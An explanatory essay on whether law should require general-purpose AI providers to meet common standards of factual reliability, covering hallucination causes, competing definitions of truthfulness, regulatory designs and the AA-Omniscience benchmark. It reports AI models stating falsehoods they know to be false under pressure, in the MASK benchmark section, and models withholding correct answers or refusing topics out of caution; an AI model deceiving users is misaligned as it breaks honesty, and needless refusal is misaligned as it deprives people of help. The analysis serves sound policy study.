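# Should Every Provider of General-Purpose AI Models Have to Meet Common Standards for Factual Reliability?

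## What a truth-monitoring standard would ask of AI companies

A general-purpose AI model, which some writers call a foundation model, is a program that can handle many kinds of task, from answering questions to writing code. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A provider is the company or group that develops and releases such a model. A deployer is a business or public body that builds the model into its own product or work, such as a hospital that uses one to summarise patient notes or a bank that uses one to answer questions on its help page.

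General-purpose AI models sometimes present false or unsupported statements as fact, which researchers call hallucinations. Truth-monitoring means measuring how often a model's statements are false, before release or in use, and acting on the result. Some providers already do part of this voluntarily. Governments, courts and scholars disagree about whether the law should require it of every provider, and in what form. The answer depends a good deal on what causes the errors and what would be measured.

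### How a language model comes to state falsehoods

In pretraining, the first stage of a language model's development, an algorithm adjusts the model until it predicts the next word well across a huge collection of documents. The documents are not labeled true or false, and the model learns whatever patterns help it predict. Models rarely misspell because spelling follows regular patterns, but there is no such pattern for working out someone's birthday. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares the problem to sorting photographs of pets by the pet's birthday, which even a very good algorithm could not do because the photographs don't contain that information.

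Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, turned this intuition into a proof. Any model that assigns probabilities to statements can double as a judge of validity: count a statement as valid if its probability exceeds a certain threshold, and as an error otherwise. They showed that

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − V/E − δ

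where V is the number of valid statements, E the number of possible errors, and δ a measure of how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text. For birthdays V/E is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Pretraining also pushes δ towards zero. So where nobody could sort the valid statements from the invalid ones, a freshly pretrained model must produce errors, even if every document it learned from was correct. For facts that follow no pattern, the error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, one should expect false answers on at least a fifth of birthdays. National capitals turn up again and again, and models rarely get them wrong.

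Other errors have other causes. Models copy falsehoods from their training text. They process text in chunks rather than letter by letter, which makes them poor at counting letters. Models have also often invented book and article references, which is harder to explain because most publications appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

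Later stages of training remove many of these errors, and hallucination has become much rarer since the early models. It persists partly because most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of the same work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three wrong dates. Web search helps with such questions, but the incentive to guess remains when the search finds nothing.

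OpenAI says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is unsure. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, object that this would also withhold many correct answers. Suppose a model attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its confidence is accurate on average but useless for picking out the wrong answers. Real models' confidence scores are more useful than that, but not by enough to avoid the problem. In a simulation of a model that errs on 25% of questions, cutting errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers also discarded 52% of the correct ones. The simulated confidence scores rated 0.71 for separating right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At 0.85, the top of the usual range in the studies Yona and colleagues reviewed,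 the loss was still about 28%. Several of those studies tested models that are now old, so today's figures may be better. They also argue that models have improved at factual questions mostly by storing more facts, and much less by getting better at identifying which facts they have stored. If so, a better model makes fewer errors but states the remaining ones just as confidently.

### Five things "truthful" can mean

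A user might ask "What is the capital of Saudi Arabia?" after pasting in a travel brochure that wrongly names Jeddah instead of Riyadh.

Factual accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. If the question is what the capital of Saudi Arabia is, "Riyadh" counts as correct and "Jeddah" does not. The international technical definition, which Cobun Zweifel-Keegan quotes in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, refers to closeness to true values "or the values accepted as being true". A regulator would have to say who decides which values are accepted. That is easy for capitals, but it may be the main source of disagreement for disputed history or politics.

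Faithfulness is agreement between an answer and the source text the model was given, whether or not that text is true. Suppose a brochure wrongly names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia. If a user asks which city the brochure names, the faithful answer is Jeddah, and answering Riyadh would be unfaithful even though Riyadh is the capital. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025), a survey of the research, treats failures of fact and failures of faithfulness as separate types of hallucination. A model could therefore pass a test of summarising while repeating every mistake in the source documents.

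Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. It is usually compared to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. A model that gives Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia with 30% confidence is wrong, but it may still be well calibrated if about 30% of its answers at that confidence are right.

Abstention is declining to answer or admitting ignorance. "I don't know" is never a hallucination, and it never adds to accuracy either. OpenAI published a comparison of two of its 2025 models, both long superseded, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

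| Result on SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong answers | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct | 33% | 99% |

The last row can be calculated from the other three. The two models are nearly level on accuracy, with o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave almost three times as many false answers. OpenAI uses "hallucination rate" for the second row, and by that definition o4-mini's rate is 75%. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, uses the term for the last row, which makes the rate 99%. The term therefore means little unless one names the test. Here it has the AA-Omniscience meaning unless another test is named.

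Finally, a model is honest when it says what it internally represents as true. A model that has learned that Jeddah is the capital of Saudi Arabia, and says so, is honest but inaccurate. If a model answers "Riyadh" whenever someone asks neutrally, but writes "Jeddah" in an advertisement because the client's instructions push it to, it is dishonest even though it has the fact right. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *The MASK Benchmark*. They asked each model about a fact several times in neutral terms, took a consistent answer as its belief, and then gave it a reason to say otherwise. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, and the ranking has surely changed, but the result still shows that accuracy and honesty can move in opposite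 directions.

However, a rule about honesty alone would miss many false answers. When a model's answers to neutral questions conflict, Ren and colleagues record that it has no belief and do not count a lie. The three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for one person would therefore not count as lies.

Yona and colleagues propose a standard between honesty and calibration, in which the wording of each answer should match the model's internal confidence in it. On their view, a wrong answer with a suitable hedge is not a hallucination. If "Possibly Jeddah, I'm not certain" were wrong, it would be an error on an accuracy test but acceptable under their definition. A model could not meet the standard by hedging everything, because the doubt it expresses has to match its confidence in each answer. A legislator who wrote "hallucination" into a statute would need to choose between these readings.

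### What the rule could require

A disclosure rule requires a company to publish specified measurements or facts. For example, every provider might have to test its models on the same questions and report the shares of right, wrong and missing answers. The rule would set no minimum score, and buyers would judge the results themselves. The choice of measurements can affect which model looks better. If OpenAI had published only the first row of its table, o4-mini would have looked like the better model.

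A performance standard sets a level that a product must reach. A minimum of 23% accuracy on SimpleQA would have admitted o4-mini and barred gpt-5-thinking-mini, while a 50% limit on wrong answers would have done the reverse. A model can also meet a limit on wrong answers by refusing most questions, so a sensible standard would have to limit errors and refusals together. Yona and colleagues similarly want researchers to report the whole curve of errors against lost correct answers, because a single figure can make more refusals look like an improvement.

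A process standard requires a company to take certain steps but does not require a particular result. The steps might include testing before release, keeping a record of known weak subjects, and correcting errors that users report. An inspector can check all of this from documents, but a provider can complete every step and still release a model that is often wrong.

Or the law could require a working method for catching falsehoods while a model is in use. A detector estimates whether a given statement is false, either as the model writes it or afterward. It checks what users receive, whereas the other requirements can be met largely with test questions. Guidance from the US standards agency NIST, quoted in the IAPP article, describes "ongoing testing or monitoring" as a common way to assess systems already in use. But detectors face the same difficulty as abstention. Alansari and Luqman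 note that methods based on a model's uncertainty often fail when the model is confident and wrong. It is also unclear who should run a detector. The provider can see the model's internal signals, but the deployer usually knows better which documents the answer should agree with.

### Why buyers might not be able to sort this out themselves

Competition pushes sellers to improve their products when buyers can tell good ones from bad. But someone who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction usually doesn't know the answer, and a false reply reads much like a true one. Economists call a service a credence good when buyers find its quality hard to verify, and *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) applies the idea to language models sold as a service. If buyers cannot judge reliability, they will not pay extra for it, and a provider that spends money on it may lose out to one that does not, a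 problem known as the "market for lemons".

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 330 people each made 30 decisions about suspicious hotel reviews, loan applications and possible skin cancers. For each decision, they could choose for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, some of which were low-quality "lemons". Without any information about the systems, participants picked lemons about as often as they would have at random, and they learned little over the rounds. Accuracy scores helped, even though they left out a second measure of quality. Average earnings rose by 36 coins per task in markets with few lemons and by 24 in markets with a moderate number, but where lemons dominated, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Even with full information and access to a system that was right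 90% of the time, participants in lemon-dominated markets delegated only 58% of decisions.

The experiment is decent evidence that a simple published score can help people choose. But its scores were accurate and measured performance on the task at hand, whereas a chatbot's score on a public test measures how well it answers other people's questions.

False output can also harm people who neither provide the product nor chose to use it. A chatbot may wrongly tell a user that a named man has a criminal record, or a doctor may rely on a false summary of a patient's history.

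A provider that trained its model to express more doubt might also lose customers to a rival whose model sounded surer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points to research in which human raters often preferred confident-sounding answers, right or wrong. Providers use such ratings in training, so this preference can influence how their models answer. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) prompted three models from 2024 to say how sure they were of their answers to multiple-choice questions in five languages. GPT-4o was the best of the three, but about 15% of the answers it gave in strongly confident terms were wrong. People tended to rely on such wording, and earlier work had found that they rely even more on plain statements with no marker of confidence.

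### The case that existing pressures suffice

Opponents dispute that any of this calls for regulation. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) argues that chatbots compete with one another and with every other source of information, that this competition can achieve much of what regulation would, and that regulators tend to overreact to new technology. Standard economic theory lends some support, since it predicts that if sellers can prove their quality at no cost, the good ones will do so and buyers will assume the worst of the rest. Erlei and colleagues reply that in practice sellers publish favorable benchmark results and omit the others.

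*Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) formalizes the argument from competition and contracts. In its model, firms buy answers from general-purpose models, check them at some cost, and resell them. Checking lowers the chance of a hallucination from h₀ to h₀ × exp(−βe), where e is the effort spent and β its effectiveness. In the worked example, where β is 0.7, two units of effort reduce a 20% error rate to about 5%. A customer who receives a hallucination leaves for good, so the firm loses all future profit from that customer. If the firm values future profit enough, this threat alone makes checking worthwhile, and firms check more when more of their customers have a lot to lose, as in law and medicine. Without repeat business, firms don't check at all.

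The result depends on the model's assumption that customers always notice a hallucination, which the other side denies. The model also leaves out third parties. It fits a law firm that checks its citations better than it fits a teenager with a homework question.

Liability is supposed to cover what competition misses. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), a study of AI agents buying and selling expert services, found that only liability solved the problem of hidden quality in one-off dealings. *The risks of AI specific liability regimes*, from the American free-market think tank AEI, accepts that hallucinations can cause serious harm and holds that courts should apply the ordinary law of negligence and fraud to them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further and defends "doing less" in general, arguing that common-law principles have outlasted many technologies while special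 statutes tend to protect incumbents. A post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog at Reason, adds that the threat of lawsuits pushes innovators towards safer designs.

Even the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, complains that lawsuits over AI produce "fragmentary, delayed signals" that neither hold bad firms to account nor guide careful ones. A lawsuit also needs a claimant who has discovered the falsehood, can trace a loss to it, and has lost enough to make suing worthwhile. Few people will sue over a wrong date in a school essay, even if a model repeats it to a million pupils. A defender of the existing law could answer that errors this minor may not need regulating.

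## Two academic proposals for a duty of truthfulness

The fullest arguments for a common duty come from two groups of scholars, most of them at Oxford. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), written before ChatGPT with the successors of GPT-3 in mind, proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods". *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) found no existing duty in European law that fitted and proposed a new one against "careless speech". Evans and colleagues worry most about blatant falsehoods, while Wachter and colleagues worry about subtle errors that most readers would miss.

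### Negligent falsehoods

A simple ban on false statements would run into problems because the regulator and the AI system can't always tell what is false. Evans and colleagues therefore define a negligent falsehood as a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this at the time. Whether a statement meets this definition depends on what information the system had and what contemporary AI can do, not on why the system made the statement.

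Suppose a sales chatbot claims that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light, but it blocks only one type, UVB. The claim would be negligent if almost all other sales chatbots would have described the hat more accurately or said they didn't know. This comparison doesn't work if one system dominates the market or if every seller's chatbot has the same incentive to exaggerate. Alternatively, evaluators could score statements for accuracy from 0 to 1 and train a set of benchmark AI systems to predict the scores. A statement would be negligent if both the evaluators and the benchmark systems scored it below a set threshold. The standard would rise as the benchmark systems improved, so a mistake excusable in one year could be negligent a few years later.

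They also considered judging AI by harm or by honesty. Harm is hard to prove, because someone has to trace what happened after the statement, and people often don't realise they have been deceived. Testing for honesty requires knowing what a system believes, and it leaves a loophole. A hat company could train its chatbot to believe the sales pitch, and the chatbot would be honest while misleading customers.

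Their argument for holding AI to this standard runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems can talk to millions of people, who often cannot tell the false statements from the true ones.
2. False statements do damage either way. People who believe them act on bad information, and people who stop trusting AI lose the benefit of its true statements.
3. The usual restraints on lying work less well for AI. Many laws require an intention to deceive, an AI system need not care about its reputation, and a company that automates its lies needs no employees who might expose it.
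4. AI systems can meet a stricter standard than people can, and at lower cost.

They conclude that AI should have to avoid negligent falsehoods even where nobody intended to deceive and nobody can prove harm.

The fourth premise is the most original. People held to the same standard would have to avoid white lies, jokes without a warning, and any statement that experts think is probably wrong. Enforcing it would take constant surveillance. But testers can examine an AI system before release, companies can keep records of its output, and few people think a chatbot has a right to lie.

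However, AI systems often write on someone's behalf, so a limit on what they may write also limits their users. Fiction is easy to accommodate, since the system can say that it is telling a story. Undercover police work is harder, and Evans and colleagues suggest that courts might license exceptions. They also expect some people to oppose the standard on free-speech grounds, an objection with constitutional force in the United States.

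### Checking before and after release

Under the proposal by Evans and colleagues, certifiers would test a system before release, and adjudicators would rule on statements that people challenge afterward. The standard could be a voluntary certificate, a condition for entering an app store, or a legal requirement for an industry or a whole country. Evans and colleagues do not choose between these options, but they note that broader rules could bring greater benefits and would do more damage if badly designed.

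Certification becomes harder as systems get better. If a model states a negligent falsehood once in every 1,000 answers, a test of 1,000 questions has about a 37% chance of finding none. Certifiers would therefore need many thousands of questions and largely automated marking. Real users also ask different questions than testers do, and a company might release a different model from the one it submitted. Outsiders have no general technical way to confirm that the two models match, so the proposal relies on occasional audits and the threat of losing the certificate.

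Adjudicators would see real conversations, which helps with both problems, but someone would have to record them and handle a great many complaints. Evans and colleagues suggest using quick, cheap software checks on any doubtful statement and saving expert panels or juries for the hardest cases. The checks would be designed to predict what a full investigation would find.

The evaluators would also need to understand each subject at least as well as the AI. Otherwise they would have to either penalise true claims they couldn't verify or accept claims that might be lies. In 2021 a group of human experts could outperform AI on almost any question, but that may no longer be true. Evaluators would increasingly have to use trusted AI systems to check untrusted ones, and would first need a way to establish which systems to trust.

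Certifiers might also block a new design because they don't know how to test it. If complying with the rules is expensive and evading them is cheap, careful companies will suffer more than unscrupulous ones. One suggested remedy is to let private regulators compete to enforce a standard set by government, which might keep costs down.

### Careless speech

Wachter and colleagues define careless speech as text that answers a factual question and sounds authoritative but is false, omits vital context, hides uncertainty, relies on a single school of thought, or cites sources that are missing or don't support it. In December 2023 they asked Microsoft's Bing why Boris Johnson had been indicted. He had never been indicted, but Bing invented a scandal and cited a *Financial Times* article about the separate troubles of Johnson and Donald Trump.

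An answer can be careless without containing a false statement, as an overview of philosophy that covered only Western thinkers would be. Evans and colleagues considered starting with a similarly broad standard but decided against it, because vague rules leave developers unsure what to do and are hard to enforce fairly. Wachter and colleagues themselves accept that observers can reasonably disagree about whether an answer is careless, which is a serious difficulty if a company's liability depends on that judgment.

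Their argument has four premises:

1. Language models give fluent, confident answers containing small errors and omissions that often only an expert would notice.
2. Over time, these damage science, education and shared knowledge, even if no single error does much harm.
3. Providers could reduce them by making truthfulness a higher priority in design, alongside helpfulness and popularity with users.
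4. European law does not require providers to do this.

The conclusion is that Europe should create such a duty.

The fourth premise takes up most of the paper. Most duties to tell the truth in European law apply to particular roles. Journalists must report accurately, advertisers must not mislead consumers, researchers must not fabricate results, and many countries require archives to keep accurate records. Chatbots do some of the work of each role but don't clearly fit any of them. Wachter and colleagues see archives and libraries as the most promising comparison within free-expression law, since people use chatbots to look things up.

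Human rights law offers little direct help, because it mainly binds governments. The European Court of Human Rights has also held that people have no right to protection from false information as such. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, targets companies that host other people's content, whereas a chatbot writes its own. Under two liability directives, both still in draft when the paper appeared, a claim required a loss such as injury or property damage, or a breach of fundamental rights. The paper also found no general duty of truthful output in the EU's AI Act.

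The closest precedent they found is a German case about Google's autocomplete. When people typed the name of a company chairman, Google suggested adding "fraud" and "Scientology", though he had no connection to either. The suggestions reflected what other people had searched for, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2013 that they violated his rights, partly because users expect suggestions to have some basis in fact. Chatbot users surely expect this even more. But the court required Google to act only after a complaint, and the case concerned damage to a man's reputation. The ruling would therefore help someone whom a chatbot falsely called a fraudster, but probably not a student who received a wrong date.

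Wachter and colleagues propose a duty that would cover both providers of general-purpose models and companies that build specialised products on them. Providers would have to take steps to align their models with established facts, draw on diverse and representative sources, report publicly on how they do so, and involve the public in decisions about contentious topics. The proposal sets no maximum error rate, so it is mainly a process standard.

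### Do small errors add up?

The case for a duty against careless speech depends heavily on its second premise, that small errors do serious damage over time. Wachter and colleagues say a full account of this damage is not yet possible, and most of their evidence is indirect. They cite experiments in which image models deteriorated when researchers repeatedly trained them on a mix of real pictures and model output. They expect text models to behave similarly and treat this deterioration as a guide to what may happen to public knowledge. The comparison is loose, since people can consult other sources and often find out when a belief is wrong.

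Another example is the Scots edition of Wikipedia. An American teenager who didn't speak Scots wrote much of it by translating English articles word by word with a dictionary, and few readers noticed. The paper reports that when ChatGPT was asked to answer in Scots in January 2024, it wrote something closer to accented English than to Scots. This may well show an error passing from a trusted website into a model, although a person made the original mistake and one example is little evidence of how often this happens.

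Their best example comes from programming. Models sometimes invent the name of a software package, and they tend to repeat the same invented name. An attacker can then publish malicious code under that name and wait for people to install it. This works because a widely used model gives many programmers the same wrong name. If programmers each made their own random mistakes, the attacker would have nothing to exploit.

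This seems to me the most plausible way for small errors to add up.

A million users of one model may all receive the same wrong answer, in which case comparing answers would not reveal the error. Students of different teachers can find errors this way because their teachers make different mistakes.

We lack evidence that people who use chatbots end up with more false beliefs than if they had relied on search engines, textbooks and friends, which are also sometimes wrong. The paper's examples date from 2023 and early 2024, and models have become much more accurate since then. Chatbots may now leave people better informed on average. Even so, there could be a good case for removing errors that are easy to avoid, but the evidence supports measuring the problem more than it supports penalties for small errors.

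### Who decides contested facts?

Evans and colleagues try to keep adjudicators out of real disputes. If an AI system flatly states that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment, they would treat the claim as negligent because it is overconfident. The system could instead say that the evidence seems to point that way but that many people disagree. It could also say that the Earth seems flat to it, if it added that almost every scientist disagrees.

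This leaves adjudicators with less power, but they still have to decide which questions are settled. In mid-2020 it was disputed whether COVID-19 was airborne. An adjudicator who treated the official view as settled might have penalised a confident warning that turned out to be right. Under the proposal, a system could still have given the warning with a caveat, and adjudicators could have reversed any penalty later, but users would have heard a weaker version of an important and correct warning.

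Evans and colleagues worry most about political capture. A government could appoint sympathetic adjudicators, whose rulings would become precedents or shape the AI systems that make later rulings. Controls on AI could also spread to people, for instance if everyone came to expect people's statements to be backed by a certified AI. They recommend basing rulings on evidence instead of precedent, and they regard any ban on opinions stated with proper caveats as a warning sign. They also suggest having several evaluating bodies, so that no single one controls what counts as true, but admit that this creates more bodies to capture.

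Wachter and colleagues argue that no single public or private body should be the arbiter of truth. They want providers to consult the public and reflect a range of views. Consultation can help providers decide which perspectives an answer should include, but it can't establish whether a claim is true. Wachter and colleagues criticise language models for turning truth into a matter of majority opinion, and a public consultation could easily do the same. They hope to avoid this through open debate and justification, but someone would still have to judge whether a provider's justification was good enough.

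A narrower duty would avoid much of this trouble by limiting adjudicators to questions with clear answers, such as whether a court case exists or what a product's warranty covers. Evans and colleagues point out that many of the benefits they hope for come from uncontroversial subjects, and they would reserve the heaviest penalties for severe falsehoods. But a narrower duty would do little about the one-sided or incomplete answers that concern Wachter and colleagues.

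### Would models say less?

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that a system could avoid all falsehoods by saying nothing, and they say developers must also aim for usefulness. But their standard almost never requires a system to answer, and they rely on it being able to decline when it is unsure. The simulation by Yona and colleagues showed that a model that withholds its doubtful answers can also lose many correct ones.

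The definition of negligence could make this worse. In the hat example, "I don't know" counts as more truthful than a false claim. If most chatbots declined to answer a certain type of question, a chatbot that answered wrongly would look negligent by comparison. Each provider would then have a reason to decline whenever its rivals did.

Caveats raise a similar problem, because a provider could attach one to every sentence. Evans and colleagues expect irritated users to prefer systems that don't. That is reasonable, but it relies on competition to correct a side effect of the rule, and a company facing large fines might add the caveats even if they irritate its users.

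Wachter and colleagues warn that models which refuse to discuss genocide or violence against minorities could help erase those events from public memory. Yet their definition of careless speech covers only text that appears factual, so it would not include a plain refusal.

### The objection that accuracy is the wrong target

Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, argue that regulators already rely too heavily on accuracy. They point to guidance from data protection authorities in Britain, Belgium and Sweden, and to reports for the EU's data protection bodies. The Swedish authority, for example, recommends retrieving information from documents, setting confidence thresholds and having people review the output. Li, Yi and Chen agree with Wachter and colleagues that subtle errors are dangerous, but they warn of an "accuracy paradox", in which efforts to make models more accurate create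 or worsen other harms.

One such harm is excessive trust. As a model improves, people check it less, so they may miss the errors that remain. Simple arithmetic suggests that this will rarely cancel out the benefit. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time and users check half of its answers, catching every error they check. Errors then get through in 5% of answers. If the error rate falls to 1% and users stop checking altogether, errors get through in only 1% of answers. More errors would get through for someone who used to check almost everything. A lawyer who checked 95% of the first model's answers would have let errors through in only 0.5% of them. People may also start to trust a better model with more important decisions, a risk that Evans and colleagues had already raised. They proposed requiring extra safeguards where the stakes are high.

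Li and colleagues also argue that accurate statements can manipulate people. One ChatGPT user reported that a conversation about sushi led to a link to a nutrition programme. An OpenAI engineer attributed the link to hallucination. Even if such a recommendation were entirely accurate, it could still steer the user toward a purchase for someone else's benefit. An accuracy test would miss this, which is a reason to add a rule about advertising while keeping the one about accuracy.

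The paper's final charge is that a focus on accuracy makes people's ideas more alike. It cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which stories written with AI help were more fluent but also more similar to one another. This lends some support to the worry about homogenised knowledge, but the experiment tested AI use in fiction and does not show that greater factual accuracy caused the similarity. Much of the paper's other evidence has the same weakness, because it concerns persuasive or fluent writing rather than accuracy.

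Li and colleagues want developers to keep improving accuracy, but they would add other safeguards: models that express uncertainty, more transparency, more power for users, and oversight by several bodies instead of one. Much of this is compatible with the duty Wachter and colleagues propose, which already covers hidden uncertainty and one-sided sources. The objection is stronger against a rule based on a single accuracy score.

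It also applies in part to the standard against negligent falsehoods, which by design does not cover statements that are true but misleading. Evans and colleagues suggest that users could address these with follow-up questions, such as whether a knowledgeable third party would consider the conversation misleading. A system that had to avoid negligent falsehoods could not falsely answer no, and a refusal to answer would look suspicious. But this protects only users who already suspect something is wrong.

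## A shared test of factual recall: AA-Omniscience

A duty of truthfulness would require a way to compare different companies' models, and the simplest is to ask them all the same questions. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and publishes rankings, has done this since November 2025 with a test of factual recall called AA-Omniscience. No law requires the test, but its results show what might happen if a regulator scored every provider on one measure, and how much would depend on the measure chosen.

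### The questions and the marking

The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025) chose these domains partly because they account for 44% of US wages and partly because people working in them increasingly use language models.

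A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other established sources. It then reworded or dropped any that were too easy, had more than one right answer, or depended on the details of one particular text. For example, one draft question was which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Several cases did, so the program narrowed the question to a Privy Council case from 2020.

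Each model answers from memory, without web search or documents. It is told to give only the answer, and to admit when it doesn't know rather than give a wrong one. Another AI model then marks the reply. In one question, the model must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is marked partially correct, "28.0" is marked incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain is marked as not attempted.

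The marking is strict about precision, so "1.5" is wrong if the question asks for a software version and the answer is 1.5.0. But it is lenient about hedged guesses. If a model responds "I don't know" when asked who invented a thought experiment, but names two philosophers who could have, the question counts as not attempted. Yona and colleagues take a similar view, that a wrong answer with a suitable hedge is not a hallucination.

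Testing without search puts every model in the same position, but many people now use chatbots that can look things up. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), argues that models need background knowledge to search well. For example, a model that doesn't know that MCP stands for Model Context Protocol might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead. That is a good reason to measure recall, but a regulator who wanted to know what users receive would have to test the whole product with search on.

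### Three scores from one set of answers

Artificial Analysis calculates three main figures from the marks:

accuracy = correct / all questions

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and the hallucination rate ignores the questions a model got right.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its "Max" setting, has the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67) on Artificial Analysis' current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The difference between the two figures means it got about 12 of every 100 questions wrong. Those 12 are among the 21 it did not answer correctly, which gives a hallucination rate of about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be from 51% to 63%.

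Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium effort, has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Its accuracy can't be much above 65%, or its net score would have put it in the top three. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, places it among the models that answered at least 45% of questions correctly. These limits give a rough comparison, with a model that never answers anything added for reference:

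| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | A model that never answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 79 | 45 to 65 | 0 |
| Wrong | 12 | 1 to 2 | 0 |
| Partly right or no answer | 9 | 34 to 53 | 100 |
| Net score | 67 | 43 to 64 | 0 |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 4% | 0% |

The hallucination rate is easy to misread. Carbon answers only about 2% of the questions wrongly, but Voss writes that it hallucinates 4.2% of the time. The same misreading would do Fable 5.2 much more harm, because a buyer would think it was wrong more than half the time, when it is wrong about one time in eight. A disclosure rule requiring companies to publish only this figure could leave buyers worse informed than before.

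LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%. It is a tiny model with 1.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, while some of the largest models have over a trillion. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models clearly tend to be more accurate but do not consistently have lower hallucination rates, so a small model can have a low rate if it declines to answer most of the questions it doesn't know.

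A model with a low rate can still give more wrong answers than right ones. When the test launched, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, 26%, but its accuracy was 16%, so it gave about 22 wrong answers for every 16 right ones.

The rates also cover different questions. Fable 5.2's rate depends only on the fifth or so of the test that it failed to get right, which probably includes many of the hardest questions, while a weaker model's rate covers most of the test. The rate therefore leaves out the extra questions that a large model gets right. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post on arrowtsx.dev, overlooks this. It cites rates from the original test of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5 and 28% for GLM-5.2 as evidence against building ever larger models.

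The post's figures show how differently models behave when they lack an answer. GPT-5.5 scored only four points higher than GLM-5.2 on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability, but its hallucination rate was three times as high. Someone choosing between them by that index would not have known this.

### Which model would a legal limit favour?

If a law capped the hallucination rate at 10%, Gemini 4 Carbon and LFM3-1.7B would pass, and so would a model that never answered anything. Claude Fable 5.2 would fail, although it gets more questions right than any other model on the leaderboard. Capping wrong answers at 10% of all questions would give the same result, since Fable 5.2 gets about 12% wrong and LFM3-1.7B at most 8%. If the law instead required at least 70% accuracy, only Fable 5.2 would pass.

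A minimum net score makes more sense. A threshold of 40 would admit both Fable 5.2 and Carbon and exclude the silent model. But this only works if good models score well above zero, and at first they didn't. Of the 36 models in the original results, only three had a positive net score, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refused every question would have come fourth. No company tried this, and every model attempted at least 42% of the questions. The top score has since risen to 67, on a harder set of questions.

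Companies can also change fairly quickly how much their models guess. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place with a net score of 13, mainly because of its accuracy. It answered 53% of the questions correctly, compared with 39% for Grok 4, so a net score of 13 means it must have got about 40% wrong. The next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a hallucination rate 38 percentage points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. A legal limit could probably produce similar changes, but it matters how many correct answers a company would give up to meet it.

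### How sure should a model be before it answers?

The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, but the penalty could just as well be half a point or nine points. For each penalty, Kalai and colleagues worked out how confident a model should be before it answers.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points, and "I don't know" earns nothing. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns it on average

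p − k(1 − p)

This is above zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). So if an examiner wants models to answer only when they are more than t confident, the penalty should be

k = t/(1 − t)

With no penalty, t is zero and a model should always guess. With a penalty of 1, as in the net score, a model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. A 75% threshold needs a penalty of 3 (the 2025 paper prints 2, apparently by mistake), and a 90% threshold needs 9. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version of AA-Omniscience might deduct only half a point, which would lower the threshold to one third.

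The choice of penalty can reverse the ranking. On the figures above, with a penalty of k, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 12k, and Carbon would score between 45 − 2.2k and 65 − 1.4k. With a penalty of 1, Fable 5.2 is ahead. With a penalty of 9, it drops to −29, while Carbon scores between 25 and 52. They change places at a penalty between 1.3 and 3.5, or a confidence threshold between 57% and 78%. This comparison is a little unfair to Fable 5.2, which might decline more questions if its instructions mentioned a heavier penalty.

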